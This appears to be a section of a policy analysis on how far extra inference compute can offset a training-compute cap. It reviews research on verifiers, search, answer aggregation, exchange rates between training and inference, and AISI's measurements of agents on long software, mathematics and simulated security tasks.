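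Adding more judges does not reliably help, because judges make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong mathematics answers in Iyengar's data were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and essentially did not improve accuracy. On the science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates. Extra calls raise the ceiling on accuracy only if they increase the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

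### Searching step by step

Tree search checks solutions before they are complete. The software has the model propose several possible next steps, scores each partial solution, extends the promising ones and drops the rest.

Checking each step could greatly reduce the computation needed. Suppose a problem has four steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, so p = 0.0001. Complete attempts would need 10,000 tries on average, or 40,000 steps. With a checker that recognised a correct step, the model would need about ten tries per step, or 40 steps in all. Even if the checker passed 1% of wrong steps, the finished solution would be correct about 71% of the time. If it checked only finished answers and passed 1% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer would be correct about 1% of the time.

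Game-playing programs have used tree search for decades. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provided the first measurement of how much inference compute can be saved by additional training. Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. Search works unusually well here because Hex has exact rules and a clear winner, and because the networks were trained to judge positions through many games against themselves.

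Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach with a language model on competition mathematics in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They trained a scorer for individual steps by having the model finish the solution many times from each step and recording how often it reached the right answer. Revising a first answer worked better than starting afresh on easier questions, while separate attempts or tree search did better on harder ones. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-N with about a quarter of the compute. Extra inference could help the model outperform one 14 times larger on easy and intermediate questions, but it barely helped on the hardest ones.

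The fourfold saving is somewhat overstated because Snell and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 attempts and left those attempts out of the compute total. Iyengar's more recent method needs only a small trial, usually 32 attempts per problem on a sample of problems with known answers. On new problems, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division of the budget. Every fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. Stopping once the verifier accepts an answer saved 5–25% of the budget.

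Step-by-step search has been harder to use with reasoning models. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) call scoring unfinished reasoning "a notoriously difficult problem" and say they know of no tree search applied to models with long reasoning chains.

### Combining partial answers

Venkatraman and colleagues proposed a method that needs no scores. They call it recursive self-aggregation, and in their main experiments it worked as follows:

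1. The model writes 16 separate answers to the problem.
2. The software draws 16 random groups of four from these answers.
3. For each group, the model reads the problem and the four answers and writes an improved one, which gives 16 new answers.
4. The software repeats the grouping and rewriting until the model has written 160 answers in all, then returns one of the last 16 at random.

The method can use correct steps from an answer that is wrong overall. In one example, the model had to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. Only one of four candidate solutions included the observation that even numbers can't end in 1. The combined solution used this observation, which left far fewer divisors to check.

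The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model from Alibaba with 4 billion parameters. Majority voting also had 160 answers to work with.

| Benchmark | One answer | Majority voting | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 43.9% | 68.3% | 73.2% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.2% | 35.0% | 47.6% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 49.6% | Not applicable | 56.7% |
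| Reasoning Gym, games | 53.9% | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| Reasoning Gym, pattern puzzles | 42.3% | 46.1% | 52.0% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 41.9% | 48.2% | 47.4% |

This let the small model match DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini (high), a compact OpenAI reasoning model at its highest effort setting, and beat them on some tests. The gain was largest in mathematics and smallest on questions that mainly test knowledge, where plain voting did slightly better. The two mathematics sets have only 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, but the gains there were much larger.

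Each answer could be up to 8,192 tokens long, so the model wrote up to 1.3 million tokens per problem. It also read four earlier answers before writing each new one. Altogether it processed up to 6 million tokens, roughly 700 times as many as for one full-length answer. For a model this small, that takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, or less than a minute on one H100 at peak speed.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Position*, a paper on AI governance, as evidence that inference can narrow the gap between frontier models and those just behind. The result shows this for the benchmarks tested, but only the small model received the extra inference, while R1 and o3-mini answered once. A rival can apply the same method to a better model. When Venkatraman and colleagues used it with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the model's score on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose from 37.8%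 to 59.3%.

The method's gains are also limited. Over successive rounds, the answers' average accuracy rose towards the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 answers was correct. That share stayed roughly constant in mathematics and fell somewhat in programming. Recombination therefore seems to work mainly by finding and spreading a correct solution that the model has already produced. This makes it valuable where no verifier exists, but it does little for problems with p close to zero.

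Post-training also affects how well this method works. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the aggregated results worse on four of five benchmarks. When the researchers also trained the model to combine candidate answers, it beat the original model on four of the five. That training took 300 steps on a 4-billion-parameter model, which is far below the MIRI draft's post-training limit.

### When more samples beat more training

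*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies the choice between more samples and more training in a model simple enough to solve with equations. Linear regression stands in for the language model. The correct answer to each question is a weighted sum of input numbers, and the training examples show this answer with random noise added. After training, the regression gives a bell-shaped distribution of possible answers to a new question, and the system draws k answers from it. A judge with its own estimate of the weights scores each draw by its squared distance from the answer those weights give, and the system keeps the closest.

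If the judge knows the true weights, the expected squared error for large k is approximately

(πs² / k²) × exp(Δ² / s²)

Here s is the spread of the model's answers and Δ is the distance between their average and the truth. The closest of k samples typically lies at a distance from the truth proportional to 1/k, so the error falls as 1/k², and doubling the number of samples cuts it to a quarter.

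Because of the exponential factor, the number of samples needed depends heavily on the base model. A model whose average answer is off by twice the spread of its answers needs about 7 times as many samples to reach the same error as a model whose average is correct. At three times the spread it needs 90 times as many, and at four times about 3,000 times as many.

Drawing more samples reduces error more than further training does when the judge is ideal and the model has already trained on plenty of data. The model's average answer is then close to the truth, so further examples hardly change it, and selecting among samples reduces the error from the remaining variation in its answers. Halder and Pehlevan model a harder task as one with noisier training examples. With more noise, further training examples reduce the error more, while the benefit of extra samples still follows the same 1/k²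 rule. The advantage of sampling over training therefore shrinks as the task gets harder.

If the judge is inaccurate enough, the error falls only up to a certain number of samples, k, and then rises. Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered grade-school mathematics questions and a weak language model judged the answers. With a much better scorer that checked each step, the error kept falling as a power of k, though the exponent was not the 2 predicted by the simple model.

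The analysis supports what Snell and colleagues saw on their hardest questions, but its harder tasks are ones with noisier examples, not ones that require longer chains of reasoning or missing knowledge. It also measures training in examples rather than FLOP and assumes independent samples, which excludes tree search and recombination. The analysis explains why inference should replace training less well on hard tasks, but because of these limits, how much inference compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute in real language models has to be measured.

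## How much training can extra inference replace?

Whether extra inference is a practical substitute for a forbidden training run depends on how much inference it takes to offset a deficit in training compute. If each tenfold deficit takes 10 times more inference per task to offset, a state with a hundredfold deficit needs 100 times more. If each tenfold deficit takes 100 times more, the same state needs 10,000 times more.

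### Ord's rule of thumb

In his February 2025 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argued that inference could break the whole strategy of regulating AI by training compute. A developer could train a model with 10^24 FLOP, well below the European Union's threshold of 10^25, and then run it with 10,000 times more inference. Ord suggested that it might perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. He based this on a rule of thumb:

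effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

If each order of magnitude of extra inference compute counts as 0.7 orders of pretraining compute, four orders count as 2.8, which makes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP equivalent to one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same rate, making up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute takes about 27 times as much inference compute (1/0.7, or 1.43, orders of magnitude).

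The 0.7 comes from a range. Ord wrote that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining, so matching ten times more pretraining could take anywhere from 10 to about 100 times more inference. He cited Jones's experiments with Hex, where it took about 15 times more, and a 2023 review by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of several ways to trade the two kinds of compute. Both studies came out before reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes Villalobos and Atkinson as expecting each technique to save around one order of magnitude of training compute, whereas Ord's example needs three.

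Ord acknowledged this difficulty in his essay, warning that many techniques reach a plateau that more inference cannot raise. He kept the example in a revised version for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), but concluded only that inference scaling "complicates" training thresholds. He added that models above a threshold can use extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be ones with a lot of training compute. He also noted that developers keep pushing the plateaus back. On one set of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. These are different models, though, so some of o3's advantage came from its training.

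### Testing the rule on published benchmarks

Ruiloba Portilla carried out the main test of Ord's argument in August 2026. He matched benchmark scores and output-token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests commercial and open models, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The four benchmarks were GPQA Diamond's science questions, the 2025 AIME, a test of reasoning over long documents, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions.

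He grouped the models into bands of training compute, each spanning about a factor of three, and grouped their runs into eight bands by the number of tokens used. He then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. A model with less training could often reach the same score, but only by using more tokens.

In a second chart, he put training compute on one axis and inference tokens on the other, and coloured each area by score. Areas with the same score form a rough L shape. Around the bend of the L, a developer can replace some training with inference. Along one arm, the model has so little training that more tokens no longer raise its score. Along the other, it writes so few tokens that more training hardly helps. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise describes this tradeoff as limited to a range,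 often a few orders of magnitude.

The position of the bend depends on the benchmark. On the long-document test, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP to get the same score.

### The headline rate

Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much. His appendix bases this figure on the number of tokens that models needed to score 0.70 on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is an increase of only about 14 times, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. By his own data, a state would therefore need a little over half as many extra tokens as he concludes for each order of magnitude of training compute it saved.

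The increase in tokens also overstates the increase in computation, because a smaller model uses less computation per token. Under the usual scaling rules, a developer with ten times less training compute would choose a model with about 3.2 times fewer parameters, so fourteen times more tokens would take only about 4.5 times more computation. The saving may be much smaller for sparse models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about nine times less training compute than gpt-oss-120b, but it has only 1.4 times fewer active parameters (3.6 billion versus 5.1 billion). For a pair like that, fourteen times more tokens would take about ten times more computation.

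The rate may also be too favorable for a capped state, because the comparison may be partly between older models without reasoning training and newer ones with it. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark run. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each run covered them once, the models with more training used about 560 tokens per question, which is typical of an ordinary chat model, and those with less training used about 8,100, which is typical of a reasoning model. A state whose rival also has reasoning models couldn't count on the same rate.

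The training estimates are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26, and labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. An error of that size could move a model into a different band. The bands are also wide, so the average difference in training compute between two groups may not be exactly tenfold.

Ruiloba Portilla says his main limitation is scarce data. After he divided the runs by training compute, tokens and release date, few remained in each group. He could not tell whether the exchange rate was changing over time. Most of his benchmarks also had answers that are easy to check. His rate is best treated as one measurement, at one score on one benchmark, that happens to fall inside the range Ord had already proposed.

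### Two models on either side of the cap

The gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI released them together and each can run at several levels of reasoning effort. One is also above the MIRI draft's cap and the other below it. Ruiloba Portilla compared both models at low and high effort on each benchmark. From the four scores, he calculated how many points each model gained when its tokens increased tenfold, and how many points the larger model's extra training was worth.

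The exchange rate, in orders of magnitude, is the number of points gained from a tenfold increase in training divided by the number the smaller model gains from a tenfold increase in tokens. If those gains are 12 and 10 points, the smaller model needs 1.2 orders of magnitude more tokens to catch up, or about 16 times as many. If it gained only 3 points from the extra tokens, it would need 10,000 times as many.

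At equal token budgets, the larger model scored higher on every benchmark. The value of extra tokens varied much more:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gain from extra tokens, larger model relative to smaller |
|---|---|---|
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 5.15 times as large |
| τ²-bench | Using tools to serve a customer | Smaller |

On SciCode, extra tokens widened the gap between the models, so if both developers used ten times more inference, the model with less training would fall further behind. On τ²-bench, the smaller model caught up somewhat. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model tended to gain more from extra tokens on the harder benchmarks, and suggested that the smaller model could already handle the easier ones.

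He concludes from this that inference substitutes for training most effectively on hard, long tasks, but his figures seem to support the opposite. If the model with more training gains most from each token on hard tasks, then training and inference are complements there, and a state with too little of one can't easily make up for it with the other. Similarly, Snell and colleagues found that extra inference helped a small model least on the hardest competition mathematics questions. His evidence covers only one family of models, though, and two effort settings are too few to show where a curve begins to flatten.

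### From the cap to the frontier

The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A state that trained a new model at the 10^24 FLOP cap would have 500 times (2.7 orders of magnitude) less training compute than Grok 4. If it started from gpt-oss-120b, it would have about 100 times less. The table extends each exchange rate over both gaps.

| Basis for the exchange rate | Per tenfold cut in training | From gpt-oss-120b (100-fold gap) | From a new model at the cap (500-fold gap) |
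|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, most favourable | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 14 | 210 | 1,400 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, headline | 25 | 630 | 6,000 |
| Ord, rule of thumb | 27 | 720 | 7,200 |
| Ord, least favourable | 100 | 10,000 | 250,000 |

Ruiloba Portilla's rows are measured in tokens, while Ord's are measured in computation. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, the model at the cap would have about 1/22 as many parameters as the frontier model and need proportionally less computation per token. Generating 1,400 to 6,000 times more tokens would then take roughly 60 to 270 times more computation. With sparse models, this computation multiple could be several times higher.

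On a task where the frontier model generates 10,000 tokens, the state's model would have to generate between 14 million and 60 million. At 100 tokens per second, a single chain of that length would take from a day and a half to a week. The state could divide the work among many parallel attempts, but then it would need a reliable way to choose between them.

These multiples assume that the exchange rate between training and inference stays the same across the whole gap, but there is little evidence that it does. Ruiloba Portilla measured it over one order of magnitude of training, at a score that models on both sides could reach. Frontier models score much higher than 0.70 on GPQA Diamond. If a small model gains 8 points from each of two tenfold increases in tokens and then levels off, it gains 16 points in total, and no amount of extra inference will let it catch a rival that is 20 points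 ahead.

However, the observed plateaus are weaker evidence than they look. The charts compare different models, mostly at their usual settings, so the highest token band contains the models that write the most, some of which may be inefficient. A curve must also flatten as scores approach 100%, even if the models could still improve on harder questions. And Ruiloba Portilla's data cover single benchmark runs, so they leave out repeated sampling and filtering. Nobody has demonstrated a trade over 2.7 orders of magnitude on these benchmarks, but the plateaus don't show that it is impossible.

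A frontier model's lead can also be smaller than its training compute suggests. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not judge Grok 4 to be markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. xAI seems to have got less out of each training operation than its competitors, so a state trying to match Grok 4 may have to make up for less than the full 500-fold gap in training compute.

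### Designing a model for heavy inference

So far the base model has been a given. A state that trains a new model under the cap can also design it for heavy inference from the start. In April 2026, Roberts and colleagues published a scaling law for this choice, which they call train-to-test scaling:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^g

L measures how often the model fails to solve a problem in k attempts (technically, the average negative logarithm of pass@k), so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error the developer cannot remove, and the researchers fit the other constants to experiments. The last three terms shrink as the developer uses a larger model, more data or more attempts.

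The developer has fixed budgets of 6ND FLOP for training and 2Nk FLOP for inference at each token position in the answer, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and k is the number of attempts at each problem. A larger model therefore leaves less training data and fewer attempts. Standard scaling laws include only the effect of having less data, and a common rule of thumb based on them is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. When the effect of having fewer attempts is also included, the best choice is a smaller model trained on more tokens.

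With 10^24 FLOP, the standard rule gives a model with about 90 billion parameters, trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. The same budget could train a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. The smaller model uses one-ninth as much compute per attempt, so a fixed cluster could make nine attempts with it for every one with the larger model. The cap allows this because it limits only the product of parameters and training tokens.

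Roberts and colleagues tested the idea on 106 small models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, including 21 that they trained far beyond the standard ratio. They compared models with the same training and inference budgets. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters solved 49.9% of the problems, against 27.3% for the best conventional choice, which had 455 million. The smaller model could make about 27 attempts within the budget, and the larger one about two. Small models with extra training won on all eight tasks, and they still won on the three where the researchers also tested fine-tuned models.

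The equation also implies a limit on how much training extra attempts can replace. As k grows, the last term falls from G towards zero, but the terms for model size and data don't change. Extra attempts can therefore make up for a smaller training run only if the smaller run raises those two terms by less than G in total. This gives the same L-shaped curves that Ruiloba Portilla saw in his data. However, Roberts and colleagues assumed this additive form, and it can't be exact for very large k, because with a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, a model eventually solves every problem it has any chance of solving.

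These experiments were much smaller and simpler than a national AI programme would be. The largest training run used 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/40,000 of the cap, and the tasks were simple enough for very small models. The scores also use pass@k, so they reflect practical performance only if someone can recognise a correct attempt. There may be a limit to how small a useful model can be. Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found a critical size below which a model can't learn rare and complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up its capacity. Developers have nonetheless been making models smaller relative to the standard optimum for commercial reasons. He estimates that this relative size has been halving about every 15 months.

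A capped developer would also have to divide its budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments on this choice in models with 20 million to 680 million parameters. When the total budget was small, putting most of it into pretraining worked best, because reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak starting point. As the budget grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose. But for the larger models, more reinforcement learning hardly changed pass@16, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it, while more pretraining could raise it. If this holds at scale, a state that plans to rely on many attempts should be careful about moving compute out of pretraining.

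### Stopping training early

*FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Huawei, tests a more direct form of substitution, in which the developer stops training early and makes up for it with extra attempts. The group used models whose developers had published intermediate versions. Their best-known result comes from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. An early version with 92% less training and eight attempts per exercise matched the finished model with one attempt. The saving fell to 85.5% once the group counted the inference used to decide when to stop.

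A saving of 92% cuts training thirteenfold but requires eight times more inference, an exchange rate of only about 6. A state should not expect to do as well, for several reasons.

TinyLlama had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, or 1,800 per parameter. A model that small learns little from the end of such a long run, so stopping early loses little. The gap between a capped model and a frontier model is different because the frontier developer can spend the extra compute on a larger model as well as on more data.

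The comparison also gives extra attempts only to the less-trained version. When Amer and colleagues gave both versions the same number of attempts, the fully trained one did better. Some of the other results are noisy. A version of Pythia-2.8B from just over halfway through training solved 8.8% of the exercises with eight attempts, while the finished model solved 6.7% with one. But the early version solved 8.5% with one attempt, so extra inference explains very little of its advantage.

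The headline result relies on pass@k, too. For a 3-billion-parameter mathematics model, Amer and colleagues also used a real verifier, a small model that scored the steps of each solution. They compared versions given 10 billion and 50 billion tokens of additional mathematical training. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| Attempts | 10 billion tokens, pass@k | 50 billion tokens, pass@k | 10 billion tokens, real verifier | 50 billion tokens, real verifier |
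|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.7% | 29.0% | 12.9% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 53.8% | 59.1% | 19.4% | 37.6% |
| 32 | 67.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| 64 | 74.2% | 76.3% | 34.4% | 44.1% |

With a single attempt, the version with more training solved 15.1%. The version with less training could beat that with 16 attempts, even with the real verifier. When the version with more training also made 16 attempts, 32 attempts were more than enough to match it under pass@k, but with the real verifier even 64 fell short, at 34.4% against 37.6%. An exchange rate based on pass@k can therefore make a trade look favourable when it fails in practice.

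Amer and colleagues could not test the method on a frontier model's pretraining because developers do not publish intermediate versions. Their largest pretraining test used a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-30B on school mathematics, and an early version with two attempts beat the final one by more than 10 percentage points. But the final version had got worse during fine-tuning, so the result is weak evidence about replacing pretraining. They also derive a limit on how much a developer can use a model whose training was stopped early before the extra inference cancels out the saving in training compute.

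### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Deployed models provide evidence at a much larger scale, though their developers disclose less about them. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on useful work such as coding and search. Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training, so they could expand post-training to get the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning methods while adding little to total compute.

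Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could have reached the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training. The user then pays for longer answers. This roughly tenfold reduction is the largest replacement of frontier training for which there is reasonable evidence.

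OpenAI's gain over GPT-4.5 would be hard to repeat, because GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training and nobody had yet applied it to a model of that size. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had chosen a smaller model partly because it lacked the time, data and experimental compute to apply the new methods to a larger one. Epoch AI expected the next generation to use more training compute again, since post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large share of the total. A rival outside the agreement could combine a large pretraining run with heavy inference, while a capped state would have only the inference.

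### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3

The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to match a stronger model by letting its own model reason for longer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes Speciale, an experimental version trained with a weaker penalty on long answers. The table compares Speciale with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Codeforces results are competitive programming ratings, and the other results are percentages of correct answers.

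| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | Tokens used by Speciale relative to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 96.0 | 95.0 | 1.5 times |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 99.2 | 97.5 | 1.7 times |
| IMOAnswerBench (mathematics) | 84.5 | 83.3 | 2.5 times |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.7 | 90.7 | 2.1 times |
| Codeforces (programming) | 2,701 | 2,708 | 3.5 times |
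| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 2.0 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic knowledge) | 30.6 | 37.7 | 2.3 times |

Goemans and colleagues cite this result as a case in which 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens let a model outperform a generally superior one. That is true of the mathematics tests, but on the two tests that depend most on knowledge, Speciale stayed 6 to 7 points behind while using about twice as many tokens. Both models also answered nearly every question correctly on two of the three mathematics tests, so Gemini could not have shown much of a lead on those.

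Nobody outside Google knows how much compute Gemini 3 Pro took to train, so these figures do not show how much training compute the extra inference replaced. Some of the gain came from training rather than inference, because DeepSeek trained Speciale exclusively on reasoning data and added material on mathematical proofs.

That training would have exceeded the MIRI draft's limits. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the original V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For V3.2, DeepSeek continued pretraining for another 944 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Post-training cost more than 10% as much as pretraining, which suggests at least 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Both of these later stages exceed the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Under the draft, a state could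 run Speciale, but it could not repeat the training that turned V3 into Speciale without splitting it up or getting an exception.

DeepSeek-AI attributes the gap in knowledge to having used less training compute and plans to close it with more pretraining, which a training cap would forbid. Web search narrowed the gap on Humanity's Last Exam, where the standard version of V3.2 was 12.6 points behind Gemini 3 Pro without search and 5 points behind with it. A model that can look facts up does not need to have learned all of them in training, and a state could use its inference capacity to run those searches.

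## On which hard tasks do the returns continue, and where do they stop?

Most of the exchange rates so far come from exam questions with short answers. For work that takes a person hours or days, the best evidence comes from the UK's AISI, which spent much of 2026 measuring how agents perform when allowed tens of millions of tokens per task.

### Success against token budget

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at each task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When an attempt grew too long for the context window, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could keep submitting new answers during an attempt. In half of the attempts, the software reported whether each answer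 was correct, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

TerminalBench tests models on command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Pro on changes to real software, and FrontierMath on very hard mathematics problems. HealthBench tests them on medical conversations, which a language model grades against physicians' criteria. The table shows how much the models gained on these and on Humanity's Last Exam when the budget rose above the highest level in common use. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget, so that the rows are comparable.

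| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

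McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the two software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond the usual token budgets. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, however, the gain looks small mainly because the tested budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. All six models were still improving when they reached that limit. Below the usual budgets, extra tokens helped a great deal on both benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks because it rests on 12 problems.

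Returns also continued on security tasks. AISI gave ten models 71 short exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens, and all ten were still improving at the limit. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On simulated company networks, which require a long series of connected steps, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens.

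Each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. In the study with Irregular, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 3 points, a model that solves 40% of tasks needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many tokens, to reach 70%. Beyond some budget, a single attempt is also no longer worth continuing. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success, including the cost of failed attempts, first fell and then rose as the budget grew. Past the low point, more of the tokens went to attempts in which the model had already made a fatal error or hit a problem it couldn't solve.

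### Newer models gain more from the same budget

Newer models gained more from a large budget than older ones, which levelled off sooner. This is the most important result for a state whose base model stays fixed. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. On one simulated network, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped making progress well short of the goal, even when it had tokens left from its budget of 100 million. Claude Mythos Preview, released seven months later, levelled off only after completing most of the steps.

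McFadyen and colleagues separated three possible reasons why newer generations of models performed better. Newer models solved tasks that older ones could not solve reliably at any tested budget, and this effect was largest in mathematics and security. They also succeeded more often on the tasks within their reach, on every benchmark except HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six benchmarks in this analysis. If newer models had only been more efficient, a state could have made up the difference with more chips, but more chips may not enable an older model to solve tasks beyond its reach.

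AISI measured the effect of the token budget by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. On AISI's short security exercises, raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. Horizons at the smaller budget had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, the same sevenfold increase would take about 13 months without the extra tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives a shorter doubling time of 67 to 91 days for recent models at the smaller budget, which would reduce the benefit of the extra tokens to between six and eight months of progress.

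A state gets this benefit only once for each twentyfold increase, and only if its model can still use the extra tokens. A rival can use the larger budget too. According to The Decoder, the frontier horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, so a fixed model falls behind faster when both sides use heavy inference. These estimates come from narrow security exercises and a single year of models, and they probably don't carry over to other work.

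The newest models also benefit less from splitting a budget among separate attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, using ten short attempts raised the average from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, it raised the average only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the four newest models did worse with the short attempts. Long attempts are harder for a large cluster to speed up, so on such tasks time may limit a state with a strong base model before the supply of chips does.

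AISI notes, however, that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the collection. A state that kept several older models could try each of them on tasks where it can reliably check the results.

### Longer human tasks need more tokens

AISI also compared token use with the time a skilled person would need. It used 78 of its own security exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For each task, it recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. This minimum rose roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that would take a person ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens.

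AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These round figures climb faster than the fitted curve, since they rise about a thousandfold between an hour and a working week of only about 40 hours. Two cases give a better sense of scale. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed a simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

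This relationship does not show that inference can replace training, since it describes how much inference a model needs when it can already do the work. A weaker model would need more. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts imply that a state starting from gpt-oss-120b would need about 210 times as many tokens as a rival with 100 times the training compute. A task that takes the rival 30 million tokens would therefore take the state 6.3 billion. Much of an agent's total is earlier text that it rereads, which chips process quickly. But if even a tenth of the total were new output, a single run at 100 tokens per second would last more than two months.

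### The simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had stronger defences than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

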